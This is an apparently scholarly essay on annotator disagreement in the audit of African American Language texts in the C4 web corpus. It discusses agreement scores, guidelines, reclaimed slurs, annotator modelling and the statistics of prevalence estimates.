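These percentages are uncertain because the team checked the prompt only on specially selected pages. At most about a third of the pages in the expert-labelled set were toxic, so the model's scores imply that it wrongly flagged 5% or 6% of the harmless ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless pages in C4, since it flagged only 2.1% of all C4 pages. But if that share was even 1%, nearly half of the flagged C4 pages were mistakes. The model could also have missed many toxic pages.

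Finally, the team trained HarmFormer, a much smaller model that can filter pages with little compute, on about 253,000 of GPT-4 Omni's labels. Measured against GPT-4 Omni's labels, not the experts', HarmFormer found 81% of toxic pages, and 88% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It could therefore score well by copying GPT-4 Omni's mistakes. It found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled toxic for hate and violence, and most of its false alarms were again pages that report harmful events or statements.

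### Why 0.77 and zero are hard to compare

The Microsoft experts worked from a written standard and reached an alpha of 0.77, while the C4 annotators had almost no definition of a stereotype and reached a kappa of about zero. The standard may not explain the whole difference, because the two projects also differed in many other ways.

| | C4 stereotype ratings | Microsoft labels |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators judged | Stereotypical or harmful representation of AAL or its speakers | Whether a page promotes or discusses any of five harms |
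| Texts | Documents labelled as AAL by a classifier, in which the annotators also found AAL | Pages selected to cover each harm, plus unrelated pages |
| Annotators | Three AAL speakers trained in linguistics or language processing | Two in-house experts in harmful content |
| Texts behind the score | About 14 per pair | 491 |
| After a disagreement | Both ratings stood | The team discussed the page and refined the guidelines |

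Most of these differences probably made agreement easier for the Microsoft experts. Their set included pornographic sites and unrelated pages, which are easy to tell apart, while many of the C4 texts were lyrics or fragments with no context. The experts also worked for the same company and may have shared assumptions before they read any guidelines. Mendu and colleagues do not report whether they calculated the 0.77 before or after the discussions. If they calculated it afterwards, it partly reflects decisions the experts made together. The C4 score is also so imprecise that the true gap could be much smaller than it looks.

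The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is better evidence of how guidelines can affect labels, because all three groups labelled the same posts and differed only in their instructions. But the experiment was about hate speech, and stereotypes of AAL may be harder to define. A fair test for C4 would randomly assign AAL speakers to rate the same texts with or without detailed guidelines.

### Who writes the standard?

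Supporters of written standards point out that annotators always apply some standard, and that writing it down lets other people see it. Nobody can say exactly what the C4 annotators counted as a stereotype, so it is hard to argue that they were wrong or to repeat their work on another corpus. With written guidelines, critics could challenge a particular rule, and a new team could apply the same rules to FineWeb.

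The main objection is that agreement shows only that annotators followed the standard, not that the standard is good. Experts using the Microsoft taxonomy would probably all label the "ball out" advertisement Safe, because it fits none of the five harms. Their agreement would hide the objection that Deas and colleagues raise to such imitations. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't account for culture-specific sensitivities. The findings of Ruggeri and colleagues further weaken the case for agreement scores, since annotators who choose the same label may not have followed the same rule.

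Someone also has to choose the standard that annotators apply. Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people aren't involved. AAL speakers could write the guidelines, so that outsiders don't decide what offends them. But AAL speakers disagree among themselves, so any single rule would override some of them. Supporters of a shared standard can reply that averaging ratings made without definitions also overrides people, and does so less openly.

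Another answer is to use a legal definition, since a legislature has a better claim to set a standard than a research team does. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students judged whether online posts violated legal definitions of hate speech, with an alpha of 0.623 in the first round. But hate speech laws cover much more serious material than a clumsy imitation of AAL, so they would help little with most of the C4 texts.

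Defenders of open questions also argue that guidelines cover only the problems their writers thought of. An AAL speaker with no checklist might notice something the researchers would never have included. This is an advantage, although the C4 annotators' comments could be more useful than their ratings for finding out what future guidelines should cover.

Whether to give annotators definitions depends largely on what the ratings are for, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends starting any annotation project by deciding this. A developer who wants to remove mocking imitations of AAL needs a rule that different people can apply in the same way, while a researcher who wants to know how AAL speakers feel about a corpus needs to ask many more than three of them for their opinions.

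Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose testing the annotation questions before settling on final labels. Several annotators answer a yes-or-no question for each criterion. Researchers then look at the texts where at least one annotator answered yes, and check which criteria the annotators disagree on and which tend to apply to the same texts. In a trial on sales arguments in commercial documents, annotators disagreed mainly on a few criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted at least one category fitted more than one, although the categories were supposed to be mutually exclusive.

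The check can't show whether people split over a criterion because its wording is vague or because they really disagree, but researchers could find out by rewriting the question and asking again. Suppose that after the rewrite, AAL speakers agreed on whether a text's spelling mocks AAL but stayed divided on whether a lyric about guns stereotypes Black people. The researchers could then write a rule about mocking spelling and report the range of opinion about the lyric.

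## Why people from the same community rate the same text differently

Clearer wording can remove disagreements caused by a vague question, but people from the same community may still answer differently when they understand the question in the same way. The three annotators in the C4 study all spoke AAL and had similar training, yet their agreement on stereotype and appropriateness was low. Deas and colleagues attribute this to personal perspective. They may be right, but unclear text or tired annotators can also cause disagreement and lead to the same agreement score.

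### The text, the task and the annotator

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and trace it to three sources. The text may be ambiguous, garbled or too short to interpret. The task may have unclear instructions, too fine a scale or sessions so long that people stop concentrating. The annotators may have different values and experiences, or make mistakes.

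These sources of disagreement interact, because a text can be clear for one question and ambiguous for another. An AAL speaker can easily tell that the C4 remark about drowning contains AAL. But whether it repeats a stereotype about Black people depends on who the man in it is, which readers can't tell from the text.

Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation from random variation. An annotator who objects to every lyric about guns differs from the others systematically, so a researcher could predict how that person would rate another one. Random variation includes errors such as misclicks, which a researcher can't predict.

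*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes ambiguous texts from polyphonic ones. A text is ambiguous if readers lack the information to interpret it. For example, an apparent threat to "take this bitch out" might be about a dog. A text is polyphonic if its meaning is clear but people still judge it differently. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", for example, but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. More information can settle disagreements about ambiguous texts but not about polyphonic ones.

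*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the word "variation" over "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be valid. "Variation" suits polyphonic texts well. But the argument depends on annotators usually giving their best judgement, and a researcher has to check this before treating every difference in ratings as a difference in viewpoint.

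### What a page loses on its way into a corpus

The C4 annotators rated text without the web page around it. Someone who visits a page usually also sees the name of the site, a headline, the author's name, pictures and other people's comments. C4's cleaning rules probably removed many of these clues even when they were text, because the rules dropped every line without closing punctuation, which song titles, usernames and headings rarely have.

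Without the author's name, an annotator has to guess who is speaking. The "ball out" advertisement looks quite different next to a company's logo. Another C4 text reads "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" A fan may have written it for other fans, or an outsider may have been mocking them. Knowing the forum and its audience would help the annotator decide which.

Genre and page layout also affect ratings. Lyrics without a title or line breaks can look like a personal threat or boast. A list of rappers' names makes sense as a shop's search keywords, but in a corpus it looks like broken prose. The classifier often mistook such lists for AAL.

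The classifier made the same mistake with a passage in Hawai'ian Creole containing the words "Dat Yahweh make come up from da king ohana". *Ohana* is Hawaiian for "family". The annotators noticed that the passage wasn't AAL, but a reader who didn't know the language could have taken its spelling for a crude parody of Black speech. A heading with the book and verse would have prevented that misreading. Deas and colleagues themselves list a text that includes "Catch am, catch am!" among their hip hop lyrics, although its grammar appears to be Nigerian Pidgin.

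C4 records each document's web address. Deas and colleagues looked up the AAL texts' addresses in a list of about 99,000 popular websites. Only 5% matched, and most of those were entertainment sites. The rating screen pictured in the study shows a text and a sample number but no address. Adding the address would have been easy, though it would not always identify the writer.

Leaving out the address brings the rating task closer to pretraining, where a model usually sees only the bare text. Ratings made with the source attached better reflect what the writer was doing. An audit could collect both kinds of rating and compare them to see how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

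### Annotators who disagree with themselves

If annotators disagree because they hold different, lasting views, each should give roughly the same answer when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 16 American crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The table shows how often two people agreed and how often one person gave the same answer twice.

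| Task | Two people agreed | Same person agreed with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, and even the most consistent did so on 18.5% of the texts. The rate for ordinary texts is probably lower, because the team had chosen texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

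The table also allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. On offensiveness, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time. If each person leans one way or the other on each text, and their two answers are independent draws from that leaning, inconsistency alone would produce 25.6 points of disagreement between people. Lasting differences would account for the other 6.1 points, about a fifth of the total. If some people remembered their first answers, the share due to lasting differences would be smaller.

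Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use such comparisons to sort texts. A text would count as subjective if annotators disagreed with each other but not with their own earlier ratings, and as ambiguous or difficult if they disagreed with both. By this rule, 14.5% of the texts were subjective and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult. But when two researchers read the texts and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications didn't match the rule's results. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Repeat ratings can therefore show how consistent an annotator is, but they don't prove why annotators differ.

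Experts may be more consistent than crowdworkers, but one small study suggests that expertise doesn't help much when categories are undefined. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label each with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert had only the names of the functions to work from, and repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The episodes began in much the same places each time, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29 from one attempt to the next, even though the expert had invented the categories. The C4 annotators likewise had little more than the word "stereotype" to work from. One expert reading ancient myths is weak evidence about those annotators, but the study shows that labels can vary widely even when the same person assigns them.

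Other evidence suggests that most disagreement comes from differences between people. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several answers if they were unsure. They chose only one in 83% of cases, so they usually seemed to have a clear opinion. The two findings are compatible, because a person can confidently give one answer today and a different one in two weeks.

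Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves when they rate the same text again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that measured this. The C4 study doesn't report any repeat ratings either.

### Slurs judged by the people they target

The most detailed evidence of disagreement within communities concerns reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks of researchers. Six Black annotators rated 100 posts containing the n-word, six LGBTQIA+ annotators rated 100 containing the homophobic f-word, and nine women rated 100 containing the b-word.

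The annotators received definitions of the categories but no training. They decided whether each slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of context it appeared in. They also decided whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each question except an optional one, which had even lower scores.

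| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No score is above 0.33. Annotators shared 100 posts per slur, so a small sample of texts is a much less likely explanation here than for the C4 scores. Lopsided answers don't explain all the low scores either. When annotators imagined an outsider using the n-word, they wanted to report the post in 54% of cases, close to an even split, yet alpha was slightly negative. Perhaps some would report almost any outsider who used the word, while others would report only insults. Alpha could then be below zero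 even if each person were entirely consistent.

Some disagreements came from missing context. One post said that people "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé's album and another as nonsense. In other posts, the b-word referred to a dog and the f-word to British cigarettes.

Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the annotators about their history with the words. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong more to gay men who aren't trans. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs more often than the n-word. Both interviewees who discussed the b-word first knew it as an insult to women and later came across friendlier uses at college or online. One of them complained that some posts had so little context that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

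Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is meaningful rather than noise or error. The interviews make personal history a plausible cause, but the team did not test whether people with similar histories gave similar ratings, or ask anyone to rate the same posts twice. Because no outsiders took part, the study can't show whether community members disagree more or less than other people would. It does achieve its main aim, which was to show that recruiting from the targeted community doesn't guarantee agreement.

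Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, found much higher agreement on a similar task. They selected 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, each using a slur in a seemingly non-derogatory way. They replaced the slur with a blank and filled it with each of eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators rated the resulting dataset, QueerReclaimLex, two per post. The annotators rated 15.5% of posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider.

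The same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who writes them, and a web corpus often doesn't record who did. But the annotators' instructions created part of the gap between ratings of insiders' and outsiders' posts. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including pejorative use of a slur and negative stereotyping, applied only when the writer was an outsider. The annotators in the Chance study had no such rule, and their ratings of the two groups differed less. For the n-word, they would have reported 24% of posts by Black authors and 54% of posts by outsiders.

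Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 when the text's author was in the group, 0.60 when the author was an outsider, and 0.76 overall. These scores are much higher than those of Chance and colleagues. The choice of annotators probably doesn't explain the difference, since both teams recruited through Queer in AI. Stating the author's identity isn't enough to produce high agreement, because Chance and colleagues also stated it for the questions about reporting, and their alpha still never exceeded 0.25.

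The written definition of harm is a more likely cause, given how much detailed guidelines can raise agreement. The posts in QueerReclaimLex were also more alike, because each tweet appeared in up to eight versions. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 posts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless, about a tenth of the possible combinations. They do not say whether they calculated kappa before or after removing them.

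The kappa scores also look too high for the agreement behind them. The annotators agreed on 76.7% of posts overall, so a kappa of 0.76 would require chance agreement of only 3%. They chose between harmful, not harmful and uncertain, and two people who use three answers in similar proportions will agree by chance at least a third of the time, which would put kappa at 0.65 or lower. A weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, could be higher, but the paper doesn't mention one. The gap between the two studies is therefore probably smaller than it seems.

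### Insiders, outsiders and personal attitudes

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from outsiders. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, and made further versions with added conversation. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts.

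Panels of three often disagree by chance, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that insiders and outsiders see things differently. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the groups. If alpha is calculated from distances on the five-point scale and the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, two panels picked at random from the same population would disagree on about 27% of posts.

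The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random panels would not differ so consistently across hundreds of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. An auditor who replaced AAL speakers with sympathetic outsiders might therefore overestimate harm as easily as underestimate it. However, the alpha scores combine ratings from group members and outsiders, so they don't show how well Black annotators, for example, agreed with one another.

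The added conversation, an earlier comment and a reply both written by a language model, often changed whether raters judged a post toxic. They tended to switch to toxic for posts about Black people, Muslims and women, and to harmless for posts about the other groups. The conversation brought insiders' and outsiders' ratings closer together on posts about Black and Asian people but moved them further apart on the rest.

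Annotators' attitudes, as well as their group membership, can affect their ratings. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies, including one by Maarten Sap and colleagues from 2022, that link annotators' political or racial attitudes to how they judge toxicity, including in AAL. Deas and colleagues cite the same 2022 study as evidence that prejudice can lead people to label AAL as toxic too often. Flores and Rosa's argument about the listening subject suggests that AAL speakers can also absorb such attitudes, so two annotators from the same community may differ in how much they associate AAL with crime or rudeness.

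Experience also affects how members of the same community rate a text. In 2019, Desmond Patton, a co-author of the C4 study, and his colleagues found that community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The C4 annotators were AAL speakers with academic training, so they may have been drawn towards both readings of a text about "the mob".

Demographic traits alone often predict individual ratings poorly. According to Xu and Jurgens, a 2022 study by Laura Biester and colleagues found that these traits did not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging sentiment. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographic information to models of annotators may help little. Other research found that people's moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Xu and Jurgens warn against the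 ecological fallacy, the assumption that an average difference between groups applies to each person in them. Even if Black annotators on average found a lyric less toxic than White annotators did, a researcher couldn't infer from that what a particular Black annotator thinks.

### Does low agreement show different perspectives?

Deas and colleagues reason from the C4 scores to a recommendation. Laid out in full, their argument has four steps:

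1. The annotators gave their personal views.
2. AAL speakers' personal views of stereotype and appropriateness differ.
3. The low agreement therefore reflects different views.
4. Developers therefore need to involve AAL speakers when they build models.

The first step is largely true, since the instructions asked for the annotators' "personal understanding". The second is very plausible. Chance and colleagues found wide disagreement within three communities, but it was about slurs, not stereotypes of a language.

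The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a kappa near 0 can have several causes. If two annotators each flag a quarter of the texts, but one flags mocking spelling and the other flags lyrics about guns, their choices may overlap only by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0. They would also score about 0 if both clicked at random, or if every text was so unclear that each had to guess what it meant. A small sample can also produce a low score. If the true kappa were 0.2, two annotators who had rated 14 texts in common would still score zero or below about a third of the time.

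General carelessness is the least likely of these explanations, because the same annotators agreed well on whether a text contained AAL. They could still have tired of the later questions, or changed their minds about what "stereotype" meant as they worked. Ambiguity is harder to rule out, since many of the texts were fragments without a known author.

More data could help to separate the explanations. The table shows what a researcher would expect to see if each were the main cause.

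| Main cause | The same person rates again | Written reasons | Author and source added | Many more shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different views | Mostly the same rating | Same reading of the text, different judgement | Disagreement mostly remains | Agreement stays low |
| Ambiguous text | The rating may change | Different readings of the text | Agreement usually rises | Agreement stays low |
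| Carelessness | The rating often changes | Missing, or at odds with the rating | Little change | Agreement stays low |
| Small sample | Mostly the same rating | Mostly similar reasons | Little change | Agreement turns out higher |

No column is enough by itself. An annotator may settle on one reading of an ambiguous text and give it the same rating for months, which would look like a firm opinion. The written reasons would show that the text is ambiguous if another annotator described a different reading.

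Asking annotators for their reasons can help explain why they disagree, as research on whether one sentence follows from another shows. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators' explanations showed that they often disagreed because they were judging different claims in the same text. In about 13% of items, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently, which label-based scores count as agreement. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. If two C4 annotators gave the same reason but different ratings, they would probably differ only in how strict they are.

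Some of this evidence may already exist. The C4 rating screen had a space for comments where annotators could explain their ratings or say that they recognised a text. Publishing those comments for the few dozen texts that more than one person rated would allow a simple first test.

The fourth step has a different problem, because the recommendation to involve AAL speakers doesn't depend on disagreement. If the three annotators had agreed perfectly, Deas and colleagues could have argued that AAL speakers share a view that developers need to hear. Either result would support the recommendation, so the kappa score is not evidence for it. The better argument is that AAL speakers can recognise bad imitations and bear the consequences when a model learns from them. Real differences of view would support the more specific recommendation to consult many AAL speakers instead of treating two or three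 as representatives.

### Models of individual annotators and groups

Researchers can train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a text, instead of averaging the annotators' ratings. Xu and Jurgens describe three families of such models, each based on a different interpretation of disagreement.

The oldest methods for combining ratings assume that each text has one correct label. They estimate these labels together with each annotator's error rates, such as how often someone calls a harmless text stereotypical, and give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. This works well if annotators disagree because they are careless, but if they disagree because they hold different views, these methods will treat a minority opinion as a mistake.

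The second family doesn't assume a single correct label for each text. A shared part of the model turns the text into numbers, and a separate part for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's rating. The third family replaces the separate parts with a short list of numbers for each annotator. The model learns this list from the person's ratings and combines it with the numbers for the text. People who rate alike end up with similar lists. This approach can handle thousands of annotators, even if each has rated only a few texts.

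Many models also use partial pooling, which treats annotators as drawn from a common population. An estimate for someone with few ratings therefore stays close to the average until there is enough evidence to move it. Repeat ratings would help such models separate a stable preference from inconsistency, and written reasons and information about the source would help explain the preference.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, model groups of annotators to reduce the computation. They calculate kappa for every pair of annotators on the texts both have rated, then use a clustering program to group people who agree. For example, they sorted eleven annotators of sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin texts into three groups. Each group then has its own set of labels.

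Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this method generally gave better predictions than a single majority label or a model of each individual. But Belay and colleagues measured success against the majority's label, so a better score shows that the groups helped to predict what most people thought, not that the model represents minority views well.

The method would not usefully group the C4 annotators. Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to the smallest number of annotators on any text. Most C4 texts had one annotator, so all three people would be in a single group. If the researchers used only the texts that all three had rated, each person would be a separate group. A kappa based on about 14 shared texts is also too imprecise to show which two of the three rate texts alike.

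There would also be little data for training a model of each annotator. Each person rated roughly 120 texts for stereotype, and hardly any of those texts were also rated by another annotator. If the model predicted different ratings for two people, the difference could come from their views or from the particular texts they were given.

If Deas and colleagues divided the texts among the annotators at random, each person should have received about the same share of stereotypical ones, so the researchers could compare how often each annotator gave a high stereotype rating even without shared texts. With 120 texts each and an average rate of 25%, a gap of more than about 11 percentage points between two people would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison would show whether one annotator was stricter than another, but not whether they objected to the same kinds of text.

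Even a perfect model of these three annotators would represent only those three people. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on arguments with unstated parts, different combinations of five annotators rated batches of text using the same guidelines. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.218 to 0.753, depending mainly on who was in the team rather than on the texts. Three other AAL speakers might therefore have agreed much more than the C4 annotators did, or flagged a different share of the same texts.

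## What a prevalence figure from contested ratings can mean

Because stereotype ratings depend on who gives them, it is unclear what the study's figure of 24.5% measures. Deas and colleagues present it as the share of AAL texts in C4.EN that reinforce stereotypes. A prevalence estimate like this (an audit's figure for the share of documents that have some property) could mean either of two things:

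- *True share*: the share of texts that really do reinforce stereotypes, whatever any particular reader thinks.
- *Average flag rate*: the share of texts that an AAL speaker would flag, averaged over all AAL speakers.

A prevalence figure can estimate a true share or average people's judgements. When a hospital counts fractures on X-rays, it is estimating a true share, so doctors who disagree about an X-ray can't all be right. The share of a cinema's films that people enjoy is an average over viewers, who don't have to agree about any one film. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recovering a hidden true label and estimating how human judgements are distributed.

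The C4 instructions asked annotators for their personal understanding, which fits reading the prevalence figure as the average rate at which they flagged texts. But the abstract's phrase "reinforce harmful stereotypes" sounds like a claim about the share of texts that actually do so, which needs different evidence.

### If each text has one correct answer

Suppose every text either reinforces a stereotype or doesn't, and a share *p* of them do. An annotator's sensitivity is the share of stereotypical texts they flag, and their specificity is the share of other texts they leave unflagged. Their informativeness, *J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect annotator has a *J* of 1. Someone who flags both kinds of text equally often has a *J* of 0, because their flags carry no information about which texts are stereotypical.

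Suppose also that annotators make independent errors. This means that among the stereotypical texts, knowing that one annotator missed a text doesn't help predict whether the other did, and the same goes for false alarms among the harmless texts.

The covariance of two annotators' labels is the share of texts that both flag, minus the share that both would flag by chance. It follows from *p* and the two values of *J*:

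1. Let *f* be an annotator's chance of flagging a harmless text. Their chance of flagging a stereotypical one is *f* + *J*.
2. Both annotators flag a share of texts equal to (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂ + *p*(*f*₁ + *J*₁)(*f*₂ + *J*₂).
3. Their separate flag rates are *f*₁ + *pJ*₁ and *f*₂ + *pJ*₂. Multiplying these gives the share that both would flag by chance.
4. Subtracting the chance share from the actual one cancels every term that contains an *f*, which leaves:

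covariance = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) state an equivalent result for labels of +1 and −1 and use it to rank advisers by accuracy when nobody knows the right answers.

With two categories, kappa is zero exactly when the covariance is zero. So if some of the texts are stereotypical and some are not, a kappa of zero means that at least one of the two annotators has a *J* of 0. If all three pairs in the C4 study had a kappa of zero, at least two of the three annotators would be uninformative. The published score of −0.021 is an average, so one pair may have had a kappa above zero.

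Epidemiologists have a standard way to correct a prevalence when a test makes mistakes. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) cites work on it by Levy and Kass from 1970 and by Rogan and Gladen from 1978. The correction is:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If the model labelled 10% of the pairs in a larger set as similar, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.032) ÷ 0.840, or about 8%.

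The correction divides by *J*, which is zero for an uninformative annotator. Such an annotator would flag 24.5% of the texts whether the true share was 2% or 90%. When *J* is positive but small, small errors in the estimated specificity change the result greatly. The result can also be negative if the flag rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out.

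The C4 kappa is imprecise, so the annotators may be more informative than it suggests. Suppose the true kappa is 0.37, the top of the rough interval for the three-pair average, and two annotators each flag a quarter of the texts. The true share of stereotypical texts could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. At the low end, both annotators catch every stereotypical text but also flag 16% of the harmless ones. At the high end, they never flag a harmless text but miss nearly half of the stereotypical ones. We can't tell from their agreement alone which is closer to the truth.

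The assumption of independent errors may also be wrong. Two annotators might each flag a quarter of the texts, one for mocking spelling and the other for lyrics about guns, without flagging any harmless text. The C4 question covers both kinds. If their flags overlap only by chance, kappa is zero and the true share is about 44%, so the average flag rate of 25% misses nearly half of it. The formula fails here because each annotator flags every stereotypical text the other misses.

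Raters can also make the same mistake. Parisi and colleagues analyse an extreme case, a "cartel" of advisers who all aim at the same wrong answer. So high agreement would not have proved that 24.5% was the true share, although it would have ruled out some of the alternatives.

### If the figure is a poll of AAL speakers

An average flag rate doesn't require annotators to agree about any text. One person may flag the lyrics and another the advertisements, and both flags count towards the average. But the estimate depends on who was asked, so it needs many annotators.

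Suppose three annotators flag 10%, 20% and 45% of the texts. Their average is 25%, close to the published figure. The standard deviation of the three rates is 18 percentage points, and dividing it by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of 10.4 points. The 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96, because three rates give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. The margin is about 45 points, so the average among all AAL speakers could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

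The three real annotators' rates may have been much closer together. If they had flagged 23%, 25% and 27%, the margin would be only 5 points. *Data Caricatures* doesn't report rates by annotator, so readers can't tell which case is nearer the truth.

People who speak the same language and rate the same material can still give very different ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. An audit that used only the strictest rater would have reached a very different figure from one that used only the most generous.

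The 45-point margin is also valid only if the annotators are a random sample of AAL speakers, and the C4 annotators were not. Deas and colleagues acknowledge that their expert annotators may not be representative, and hope that future work will consult a more diverse group. If linguists are more alert to mock AAL than other AAL speakers, recruiting 50 more linguists would shrink the margin without removing the bias.

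### How many texts the percentage rests on

Even if only these three annotators' opinions mattered, the published percentages would still be estimates, because the annotators read only a small sample of the texts. Texts in the lowest probability band, from 0.5 to 0.6, make up a tenth of that sample but have about 70% of the weight in the percentages.

Of the 1,054 texts, about 105 should have come from this band, and about 79 of those from C4.EN. The annotators found AAL in 44.7% of the band's texts, so they could rate roughly 35 for stereotype. The same calculation gives about 43 texts in the next band and 87 in the one after that. The two highest bands together have about 100 texts but hold less than 2% of the documents.

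If the share of stereotypical texts is the same in every band, the margin is:

1.96 × √[0.245 × 0.755 × (0.70² ÷ 35 + 0.21² ÷ 43 + 0.07² ÷ 87)]

The margin of error for stereotype is about 10 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 14% to 35%. For appropriateness, the margin is about 11 points and the interval runs from 18% to 40%. The annotators rated nearly 270 AAL texts from C4.EN, but because the texts were sampled unevenly, the estimates are only as precise as they would be from about 67 texts chosen at random.

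The calculation assumes that three quarters of each band's sample came from C4.EN, that annotators found AAL equally often in both versions of the corpus, and that the texts in each band were a random selection. It also assumes that the published rates include the texts that looked machine-written. If Deas and colleagues excluded those texts, the largest band would have only about 22 rated texts and the margin would be nearly 13 points.

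Like the ratings themselves, the margin covers only documents that scored at least 0.5.

If the researchers had drawn the same number of texts but sampled each band in proportion to its size, the margin of error would have shrunk to about 5 points. They would also have found more AAL, because annotators saw it most often in the lowest band. But oversampling the high bands did let them check the kind of documents that earlier research had relied on.

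### "More than 25%"

The abstract says that "more than 25% of AAL texts in C4" may be inappropriate to generate and reinforce harmful stereotypes. The appropriateness rate (28.9%) is above 25%, but the stereotype rate (24.5%) is slightly below it. That half-point shortfall is trivial given the 10-point margin of error. The bigger problem is that "more than" suggests a minimum, while the lower ends of the two intervals are about 18% and 14%.

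The study estimates that only 24.5% of the texts are stereotypical, so no more than 24.5% can be both stereotypical and inappropriate. A reader could also misread the sentence as saying that more than a quarter are both. The overlap could be much smaller than 24.5%. For example, an annotator found the drowning remark inappropriate but not stereotypical.

The data would support the narrower claim that three AAL speakers with relevant training flagged an estimated 24.5% of these texts as stereotypical, give or take about 10 points depending on which texts were sampled, with no measurable agreement about which ones were stereotypical.

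### Findings that depend less on agreement

An individual example can be useful evidence without a prevalence estimate. If an AAL speaker finds the "ball out" advertisement false or exaggerated, then C4 contains text that at least one native speaker objects to. Deas and colleagues encourage readers to look at the example and decide whether they agree.

Ratings of whether a text contains AAL are also reliable. If two annotators each find AAL in a third of the texts, have a kappa of 0.747, and make independent errors, the true share is between about 27% and 40%. The range for stereotype was much wider, 11% to 47%, even though it assumed a generous kappa. The finding that the classifier is usually wrong about documents it scores highly therefore has better support than either headline percentage.

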